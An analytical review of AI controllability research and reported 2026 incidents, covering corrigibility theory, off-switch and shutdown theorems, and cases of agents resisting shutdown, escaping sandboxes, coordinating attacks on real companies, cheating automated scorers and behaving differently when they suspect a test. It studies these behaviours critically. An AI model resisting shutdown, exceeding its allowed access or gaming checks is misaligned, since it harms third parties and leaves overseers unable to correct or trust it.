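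Ashby's more important point for AI is that a regulator that learns only from errors can never be perfect, because preventing every error would cut off the information it needs. A thermostat has to let the room cool slightly before it turns on the heating. Similarly, engineers who discover faults only when something goes wrong need those failures to be small enough to survive.

*A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (Li and Lu, 2026) uses Ashby's law to estimate how much oversight a system needs. It measures the variety of a system's behaviour as log₂(1 + M × S), where M is the range of tasks the system may do and S, between 0 and 1, is how capable it is across them. Since S cannot exceed 1, the oversight needed has an upper limit that depends only on the range of tasks, and the limit for a system with a million tasks is about twice the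 limit for one with a thousand. This would be a good reason to restrict what AI may do. However, the formula leaves out the possibility that a more capable system finds new ways to do the same task, which is what worries Yampolskiy. Li and Lu acknowledge that their conclusion depends on their assumption about how behaviour grows.

### Proving properties of learned systems

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what it should do. CSER cites successes including a proof that an operating system is correctly implemented. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification, which is checking that a system was built correctly, from validation, which is checking that it was the right system to build. A proof helps only with verification, so a system can satisfy its specification perfectly and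 still do harm if the specification leaves out something people care about.

Both problems are worse for learned systems. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of experimental neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had only 300 of the artificial neurons that make such proofs difficult, and the work can grow exponentially with their number. Language models are millions of times larger. Engineers could also write specifications for the aircraft networks in terms of distances, speeds and angles. Nobody has a comparable definition of harm for a system that gives advice, writes software and negotiates with people.

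Max Tegmark and Stephen Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that AI could overcome much of this difficulty. It could extract what a neural network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and supply a proof that the code meets human requirements. People would not have to trust the AI, because a small, simple program could check the proof. This partly answers the puzzle in I. J. Good's proviso, which seemed to require a docile machine before anyone could believe its advice about control. The machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that AI can now find very hard proofs. But that hypothesis was already an exact mathematical statement, whereas people would still have to write an equally exact specification for a safe AI.

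Engineers can sometimes verify a barrier around a neural network instead of the network itself. Suppose a network recommends doses for an insulin pump. A few lines of code could refuse any dose above a fixed limit, and engineers could prove that those lines work whatever the network recommends. This approach is very useful when a system can cause harm only through a few simple outputs. It would help much less with an AI adviser that might cause harm through a persuasive argument.

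Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully verify a fixed program for noughts and crosses but, as Koçak and colleagues report, says that formal verification can never reach 100% certainty for complex systems. He adds that a self-modifying system could store parts of its code outside itself, where a proof about the original would not cover them. Developers could require a new proof before each change, but someone else could still copy the program and remove the safeguards. A proof also relies on assumptions about the hardware and the people who use it. Engineers might prove that a stop button cuts the power, but the system could still persuade its operator not to press it if its goals gave it a reason to.

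## Designing machines that accept correction and shutdown

Some researchers try to design a system's goals so that it has no reason to interfere with its stop button. Most goals do give it a reason, as fetching coffee did for Russell's robot. A machine that aims to write as many reports as it can might expect to finish 100 today if it keeps running, but only 40 if its owner switches it off at noon. It could then write up to 60 more reports by keeping the owner away from the switch.

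In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues called a system corrigible if it lets its programmers change it or turn it off and does not deceive or manipulate them. Such a system also tends to repair broken safety measures, and it preserves people's ability to correct it even as it rewrites itself or builds other systems. They analysed several ways to make an agent corrigible, but none clearly met all their requirements, and they called the problem "wide-open".

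### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) describes a machine that would have an incentive to keep its off switch working. The machine aims only to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is, so it treats the person's decisions as evidence.

The machine has three choices. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or presses the switch. Let U be the value of the action to the person, and let being off be worth 0. On average, acting is worth E[U], where E stands for the average over everything the machine thinks possible. A perfectly rational person who knows U will allow the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This can never be worse than the other two choices:

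E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Waiting is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose a machine is about to reorganise a company's files. It estimates that this is worth +10 with probability 0.8, and −20 with probability 0.2 because it might delete something important. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because a person will stop the machine in the bad case.

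Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice at rate e, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

which falls to 4 when e is one third. If the person errs more often than that, the machine does better to act without asking. Sometimes this is what people would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child a big red off switch.

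They also modelled a person who seldom errs when much is at stake but often errs when little is. If the machine's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, π′ is the rate at which that probability rises with U, and P(correction) is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The machine has more reason to wait if it is uncertain about U and the person is a good judge, and less if it already strongly favors or opposes the action.

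Designers can't just make the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. In the simulations, this problem was worse when the machine had more actions to choose from. All these results concern a single decision in a mathematical model. They show what a machine with the right kind of uncertainty would do, but not how to train one.

### Machines that are confident or mistaken

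Suppose the machine is 99% sure that reorganising the files is a good idea. It now estimates that acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the person's error rate. It therefore stops waiting if it thinks the person errs more than about 2% of the time. This does little harm if its confidence is justified. But if the true probability is still 80% and the person errs 5% of the time, acting is worth only 4, while waiting would have been worth 7.4.

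A machine can make the same mistake by underestimating people. Given its original beliefs, a machine that thought the person erred 40% of the time would act without asking, even if the true figure was 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that a machine that had other ways to learn what people want could disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a single programming error can remove the incentive to obey. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the off-switch game.) In Carey's example, a machine can follow a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan worth

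2 − 52θ

where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the person knows which. The risky plan is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In one machine out of ten, however, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty machine believes that the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain about θ, but nothing it could learn about θ would make stopping look better, so it ignores an order to shut down.

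In one run out of twenty, the machine is faulty and θ is 1. Those runs reduce the average payoff over all runs by 2.5. The other runs can't make up for this because the machine never gains more than 2, so people would do better not to build it.

Carey then considers a machine hard-wired to obey the shutdown order. Its owner can tell it to follow the safe plan and shut it down if it does anything else, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can find a route around the point where people can stop it, it will take that route and the losses will return.

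These counterexamples are only on paper, and a sign error is an especially simple fault, but Carey's point is still strong. People need an off switch most when everything else has failed, including the machine's model of what they want, and the off-switch theorem assumes that this model is sound. A machine could in principle also be uncertain about its own design, but Carey argues that it would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, which no computer could do without shortcuts that might themselves contain errors.

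### Paying a machine to stop

Another approach is to compensate the machine for being switched off. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, proposed this in 2010 and called it utility indifference. The machine that expects 100 reports if it keeps running and 40 if it stops at noon would get a bonus worth 60 reports for stopping. It would then expect 100 either way and have no reason to give up even one report to protect itself.

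*Utility indifference*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, lists three aims for such a scheme: the machine should want to preserve the shutdown switch, should not want to prevent anyone from pressing it, and should not want to cause anyone to press it. The size of the shutdown bonus is therefore critical. When Carey gave a machine a large fixed reward for shutting down, it shut down even when working properly, and so achieved nothing.

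A correct bonus still doesn't give the machine a reason to keep the switch working or to put one in any new machines it builds. If it could write one extra report by using the switch's processor for something else, it would. Carey found the same weakness in a simple version of the scheme, where the machine accepted shutdown if avoiding the switch left it slightly worse off, but avoided the switch if doing so left it slightly better off.

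The designer could instead adjust the bonus continually to keep the machine exactly indifferent. But then its goals do not determine what it will do. If it settles every tie by asking a person, it will ask about every choice that affects its chance of shutdown, and there is little point in making it autonomous.

In related work, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau showed in 2016 that, under certain conditions, some learning algorithms can be interrupted and still learn the behaviour that would be best for their task without interruptions. This solves a narrower problem, because it covers what a machine learns from interruptions but not what a capable machine might do to prevent them.

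### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley investigated why it is hard to keep useful agents neutral about their own shutdown. Such an agent should shut down when someone presses a button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proved three theorems about agents that meet some ordinary-looking conditions.

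In the first theorem, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press. The agent has consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead, wants better odds of getting what it prefers, and has no objection to tampering with the button in itself. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers to keep running, and to cause one if it prefers to stop.

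An agent could avoid both by having no preference about stopping, but the second theorem shows that this would be rare. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long run, and always prefers more facts when runs are the same length. Suppose its preferences are also complete, meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Each short run can then equal at most one long run in value. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, at most 6 can be ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30.

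The third theorem says that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to prevent shutdown. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and does not care whether it shuts down tomorrow or runs all day and finds nothing. It would then give up today's 50 facts to prevent tomorrow's shutdown and find 101. An impatient agent would give up less, but it would be of little use for long projects.

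Developers could try to train the agent to dislike tampering with the button. Thornley doubts this would be reliable. The agent might learn not to block the way to the button but still mislead the person who wants to press it. Its dislike might also be strong enough in training but too weak when the agent discovers an unusually good opportunity.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorems have little bearing on catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. In Thornley's model, nobody has yet asked the agent to stop. An urgent request to stop would be evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would have a further reason to comply. Thorstad accepts that agents may not always do what people want, but argues that this falls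 far short of showing that they would cause a catastrophe after a clear warning.

Thorstad is right that the theorems do not show how likely a catastrophe is. However, his reply relies on the agent caring about people and interpreting their warnings correctly. Carey's faulty machine misinterprets them, and a shutdown button is meant for such cases. The disagreement therefore depends on how badly training can go wrong, which neither Thornley's theorems nor Thorstad's objections can show.

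### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley's proposed solution is to give agents incomplete preferences, which people often have. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after someone adds chocolate chips to the mint, although you like mint with chips better than plain mint. If you had liked pistachio and plain mint exactly equally, you would prefer the mint with chips to the pistachio.

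*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) suggests training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A POST agent prefers five facts to four if both runs last equally long. It chooses at random between a shorter run and a longer one, however much better one of them is.

Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores the probability of each run length. Suppose it will find 10 facts if people shut it down at noon and 20 if they wait until evening, and the two are equally likely. It could interfere with the shutdown button, which would reduce the chance of a noon shutdown to 10% but mean finding one fewer fact in either case. An ordinary agent compares the averages, which are 15 facts if it does nothing and 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 19 = 18 if it interferes, so it interferes.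 A POST agent compares the results for each run length separately. If it interferes, it finds 9 facts instead of 10 in the short run and 19 instead of 20 in the long one, so it does nothing.

The main advantage of this proposal is that it doesn't require the agent to have good goals. Even an agent that cared only about making paperclips would not give anything up for more time to make them.

To train such an agent, researchers give it the same task many times, hide its earlier choices from it and reduce the reward for whichever run length it has chosen more often. In one set of experiments, an agent that had just chosen two long runs would receive 0.9 times the normal reward for a third, but about 1.11 times for a short one. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* to train both language models and simple agents that collect coins on a grid.

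*Towards shutdownable agents*, in a later version posted on the forum LessWrong, reports results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen chose the longer run 99.5% of the time before training and 49% afterwards, and almost always took the best option for the length it chose. The researchers then tested whether the models would accept a lower score for a better chance of a long run, a choice they had not faced in training. The average probability of accepting fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama.

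These results support the theory's prediction, but a system that interferes with its shutdown 30% of the time is not safe. The models were also only answering multiple-choice questions about imaginary tasks. Still, Cullen and colleagues list only two rival proposals with experimental support, including Orseau and Armstrong's.

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents less useful. An agent that chooses at random between run lengths will do so even if a short run would earn it one coin and a long run a thousand. Thornley had argued in 2025 that POST agents can still be useful. In an uncertain world, he wrote, such an agent would behave roughly like a person who was certain they could not change their chance of dying at any moment. That person could still do good work, though they would presumably take fewer precautions. The experiments have not settled this, because they measured how well the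 agents did for the length they chose, not how much they achieved overall.

POST also leaves out much of corrigibility. A POST agent that wants paperclips has no reason to avoid shutdown, but it may have a reason to avoid retraining, because retraining could lead to fewer paperclips in a run of the same length. It might also build other agents that resist shutdown. One of the researchers conceded in the LessWrong discussion that POST does not rule this out, but expected that a POST agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice.

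### AI that predicts without pursuing goals

Shutdown would be much easier if the system had no goals that shutdown could frustrate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes such a system, called "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain what people have observed, and another would use those theories to answer questions. A doctor could ask how likely a new drug was to damage the liver and get a probability. The system would not decide which drug to test or try to make its answer come true.

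Bengio and colleagues also want to use the predictor to supervise AI agents. Before an agent did anything, the predictor would estimate the probability of harm, and another program would block the action if the estimate was too high. Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because the predictor is allowed to make mistakes. But people would still have to define harm, and the small risks the program let through would add up over thousands of actions.

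A predictor can also influence what it predicts. If it announced that a bank was likely to fail, customers might withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system trained on the accuracy of such predictions might come to favour self-fulfilling ones. One remedy is to ask it what would happen if nobody saw its prediction.

Stopping people from turning the predictor into an agent is harder. A short program could repeatedly query the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, then carry out that action. Companies would have a strong commercial reason to do this, since customers want AI to both give advice and do the work. The 2025 paper is a research plan and does not test a working system. Its approach seems most promising for scientific questions, where a good answer is valuable even if people do the rest themselves.

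### Written rules and separate controls

AI companies use a more direct method. They write down that their models should accept oversight, then train the models to comply. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that this training may not need to be perfect, because a roughly corrigible system will help people correct its remaining faults. Others fear that a system with different goals would only pretend to defer. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about how AI agents treat human override, finds that no result yet shows which view is right.

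Three companies published rules of this kind in 2026. Anthropic uses its constitution to train its Claude models. The company explained in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) that Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not deceive people or resist shutdown to get its way.

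Anthropic asks Claude to accept oversight because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This is close to the reasoning in the off-switch game, but the machine in that game defers only while it is unsure. Anthropic tries to avoid this weakness by asking Claude to accept oversight even when it is confident in its own judgement.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its rules for models. Models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of it. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. This should make them more helpful, but it raises the same problem as Yampolskiy's self-driving car, which had to guess what its passenger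 meant by "stop". A model that is good at interpreting intentions could still wrongly decide that someone did not mean an order to stop.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct leaves the least room for interpretation. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This means a model will sometimes abandon useful work because of a badly written rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

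A model may learn any of these rules too narrowly or too weakly, which is the difficulty Thornley described. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, conclude that controllability should be a separate aim from alignment. They call a system controllable if people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain it while it is running. An order to stop should take priority over the task, take effect in time and remain in force through later steps, and people should be able to inspect what happened. They propose placing a separate layer of software between the model and its tools, so that the layer can block an action even if the model still tries to carry it out.

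Li and colleagues tested an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 900 risky tasks that came with explicit restrictions. The agent kept pursuing the forbidden goal in 63% of them. Two existing kinds of safeguard reduced this only to 58% and 59%, which is good evidence that those safeguards were weak. It is less clear how well the test measures whether an agent would obey a stop order, because the researchers built many of the tasks from prompts designed to trick models into harmful behaviour, such as breaking into computers.

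They did not test the control layer itself, and they do not claim a complete solution. In principle, such a layer could stop Carey's faulty machine without correcting its beliefs, provided the machine could act only through tools the layer controlled.

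## What AI systems have done under test and in use

Companies already run AI agents that can write files, send messages and use the internet, so researchers can check whether these agents stay within the limits people set. The evidence comes from staged experiments and from several tests in 2026 that had effects outside the test environment.

### The shutdown experiments

In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, tested whether language models would resist being shut down. Each model worked through a series of questions and was told partway through that asking for the next one would run a shutdown script. According to Thorstad, a model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions.

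*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports that some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, despite an explicit instruction not to. The rates varied greatly between models and depended on the wording of the instruction. Palisade's post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reproduces one version, "please allow yourself to be shut down". The strongest version required the model to allow shutdown and gave this priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced the resistance but did not end it.

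Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous, according to BlueDot, which ran a short project to replicate the work. The models were told both to finish the questions and to allow the shutdown, so a model that carried on might have misjudged which instruction mattered more. This explains why clearer wording helped, but it is less convincing for models that carried on after reading that shutdown came before everything else. Schlatter et al. also found, to their surprise, that models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

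A reader of *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* suggested another cause for the resistance. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning models for completing tasks, so they may act as if a hidden grader will still score the result. If so, developers could prevent the resistance by telling the model that it scores points only if it allows the shutdown.

None of these explanations involves a wish to survive, but they still matter for control because a person who needs to stop a machine in an emergency may not have time to word the order perfectly. As Thorstad points out, though, the results do not show that resistance is widespread. He argues that most of the findings for the other twelve models may be evidence against widespread resistance, and he doubts that we can learn much from the experiment about cases where both the request and the reasons for it are clear.

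### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a particular flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, a real company that runs a platform where developers share AI models.

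The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The trouble usually began with agents whose exercise was unintentionally impossible, because they had to use a flaw that nobody could exploit. These agents looked for ways to get a passing score dishonestly. They found that they could communicate, and one of them set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. One agent became a coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

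The agents' main motive seems to have been to find out how the scoring worked. Within hours, they had discovered how to produce the hidden data without doing the exercise. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it, so they wanted a way to make their work look legitimate. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

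Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway, though at least one refused, reasoning that it was "malicious activity". Some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale and apparently to fool the automated scorer. METR found that they only rarely seemed motivated to hide from people.

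OpenAI did not know about its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, so no one stopped it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the attack to a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

The agents sought allies, information and access to other people's computers as means to a passing score, although nobody had given them these goals. The theory of instrumental goals predicts this behavior, and seeing it happen is much better evidence for the theory than a thought experiment about coffee. It does not show that the agents had goals that would last beyond the exercise, although those that risked their own scores for the group wanted something more than to pass.

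The incident also shows a weakness in testing agents one at a time. If only one agent in ten thousand would ever set up a message board, a test of a hundred separate agents would probably miss that behavior. But in a group, that one agent can change what hundreds of others do.

METR's findings about motives are less certain than its numbers. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and their remit excluded earlier incidents in training and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. They could not run the main model again, and they had so much material that they relied on AI to read most of it. Readers in the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* pointed out that this AI was mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack, and that an AI analyst had once failed to make clear that a deceptive action was deceptive. One reader argued against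 calling the report independent, since OpenAI could remove passages from it. METR took no payment and says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

### Four break-ins by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure led other companies to check their records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had also entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

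All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection live. In September Anthropic published a much fuller analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

| Model | What it did | How it treated the signs that its target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, then entered a security company's database | Kept saying that it was in a simulation |
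| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations | Decided that it was in a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

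Anthropic had said in July that these were closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe its targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation after experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the target was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw each piece of evidence without the rest of the exercise, were much more likely to conclude that the target was real.

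Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence to suit what they were doing, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It found no coordination between agents, no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the exercise. These cases are less alarming than the Hugging Face attack in one respect, because each involved only one agent. But the research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

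In a separate incident, testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and that its actions affected real people and organisations. In one run, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

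Institute researchers then recreated the exercise in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so an honest mistake about its surroundings cannot explain those attacks. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

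Biased reasoning can also mislead the people or software monitoring a model. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. This supports putting a separate layer of software between a model and its tools, as long as that layer does not rely on the model's own account of what it is doing.

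### Better scores in later models

Anthropic's later models have done much better on similar tests. In one, the company deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off area of a computer where a model is supposed to stay. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%, and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In a simulation of parts of the break-ins, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

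These comparisons probably exaggerate the trend. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 an outlier, and a return to normal after an unusually bad model would look like rapid progress. Still, 3.1% is low compared with the rates in earlier 2026 tests, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. In AISI's cybersecurity exercises, every model it tested for cheating attempted it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 9.1% for Opus 4.7 and between 11.4% and 14.1% for three OpenAI models.

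The startup Gray Swan has tested agents from a wider range of companies. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free some storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

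| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Such large differences between models of the same period suggest that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models. AISI drew the same conclusion from its own tests, as The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports. This is encouraging because developers can change their training, but it also means that the safest company's results are weak evidence about other companies' models. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a business that gave GPT-6.2 Astra 10,000 such tasks a day could expect about 80 cases of cheating a day.

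Tests can also stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. The decision is good evidence that at least one company will accept a delay when its tests go badly. The test results also show that a newer model can behave worse than the one before, so obedience does not automatically improve with capability.

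### Models that suspect a test

All these scores depend on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, which has become harder to defend. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI ran alignment tests on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in a test in 96% of cases. Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal workings as well as its words, and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audits, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models.

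A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let s be the share of tests in which a model suspects that it is being watched, a its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects this, and b its rate when it does not. Then

measured rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of runs and misbehaves in 3.1% of all runs. If suspicion makes no difference, the model misbehaves 3.1% of the time whether or not it suspects a test. But if it always behaves well when it suspects a test, all the misbehavior occurs in the other 4% of runs, at a rate of 0.031/0.04, or about 78%. The overall rate is 3.1% in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them. The 78% figure is an extreme possibility, not an estimate, because the 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests, and a model that considers the possibility of a test may not act on it.

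Researchers can directly measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it is aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company's report on Mythos 5.2 for giving almost no estimate of the size or direction of this effect. A small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that the effect is large. It placed Fable 5.2, the general-release version of the same model, in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line was added identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment covered only one environment, and peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, calls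 it very tentative.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack a simulated company when it would leave a real one alone. In Anthropic's simulated replication, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. But Mythos 5 had stated the same thing about real companies. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that it is in a simulation. This seems sensible, because a model that acts harmfully after making this claim could do so again when the claim is false.

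Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models behave better. According to XenoSpectrum, the dispute is over whether the cause is improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. Both explanations could be true, and the published figures do not distinguish between them.

Asking models about their own cheating is little help. When UK AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, though they may sometimes have misunderstood the rules. Reading a model's reasoning works better, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI in this way are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

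### How far good training carries

Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need good behaviour to carry over to new ones. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using older Claude models. After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training models on documents about Anthropic's constitution and on stories about AI behaving well also helped.

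Training on cases that closely resembled the test was less useful. It improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. A company that fixes each fault by training on examples of it might therefore get better scores without getting a safer model. Anthropic's investigation of the 2026 break-ins gives some reason for hope, because more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test that the company had kept out of training.

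InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the Gray Swan results, mentions Anthropic research from August which found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. If this is right, a company that trained models on exercises like the impossible ones in ExploitGym could reward the cheating it wants to remove, and so encourage worse behaviour.

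Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, which found that some methods generalize much better than others. But success on one set of fictional dilemmas does not show that a system will behave reliably when it works unsupervised for days.

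### Faults caught in time, or a warning

The events of 2026 fit Steven Pinker's description of engineers who test a technology, find its faults and correct them. The break-ins did limited damage, and people could still switch the agents off. Companies published what had gone wrong and brought in outside investigators. Later models scored better, and OpenAI held back one that did not. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack and Anthropic's products have safeguards that the exercises left out.

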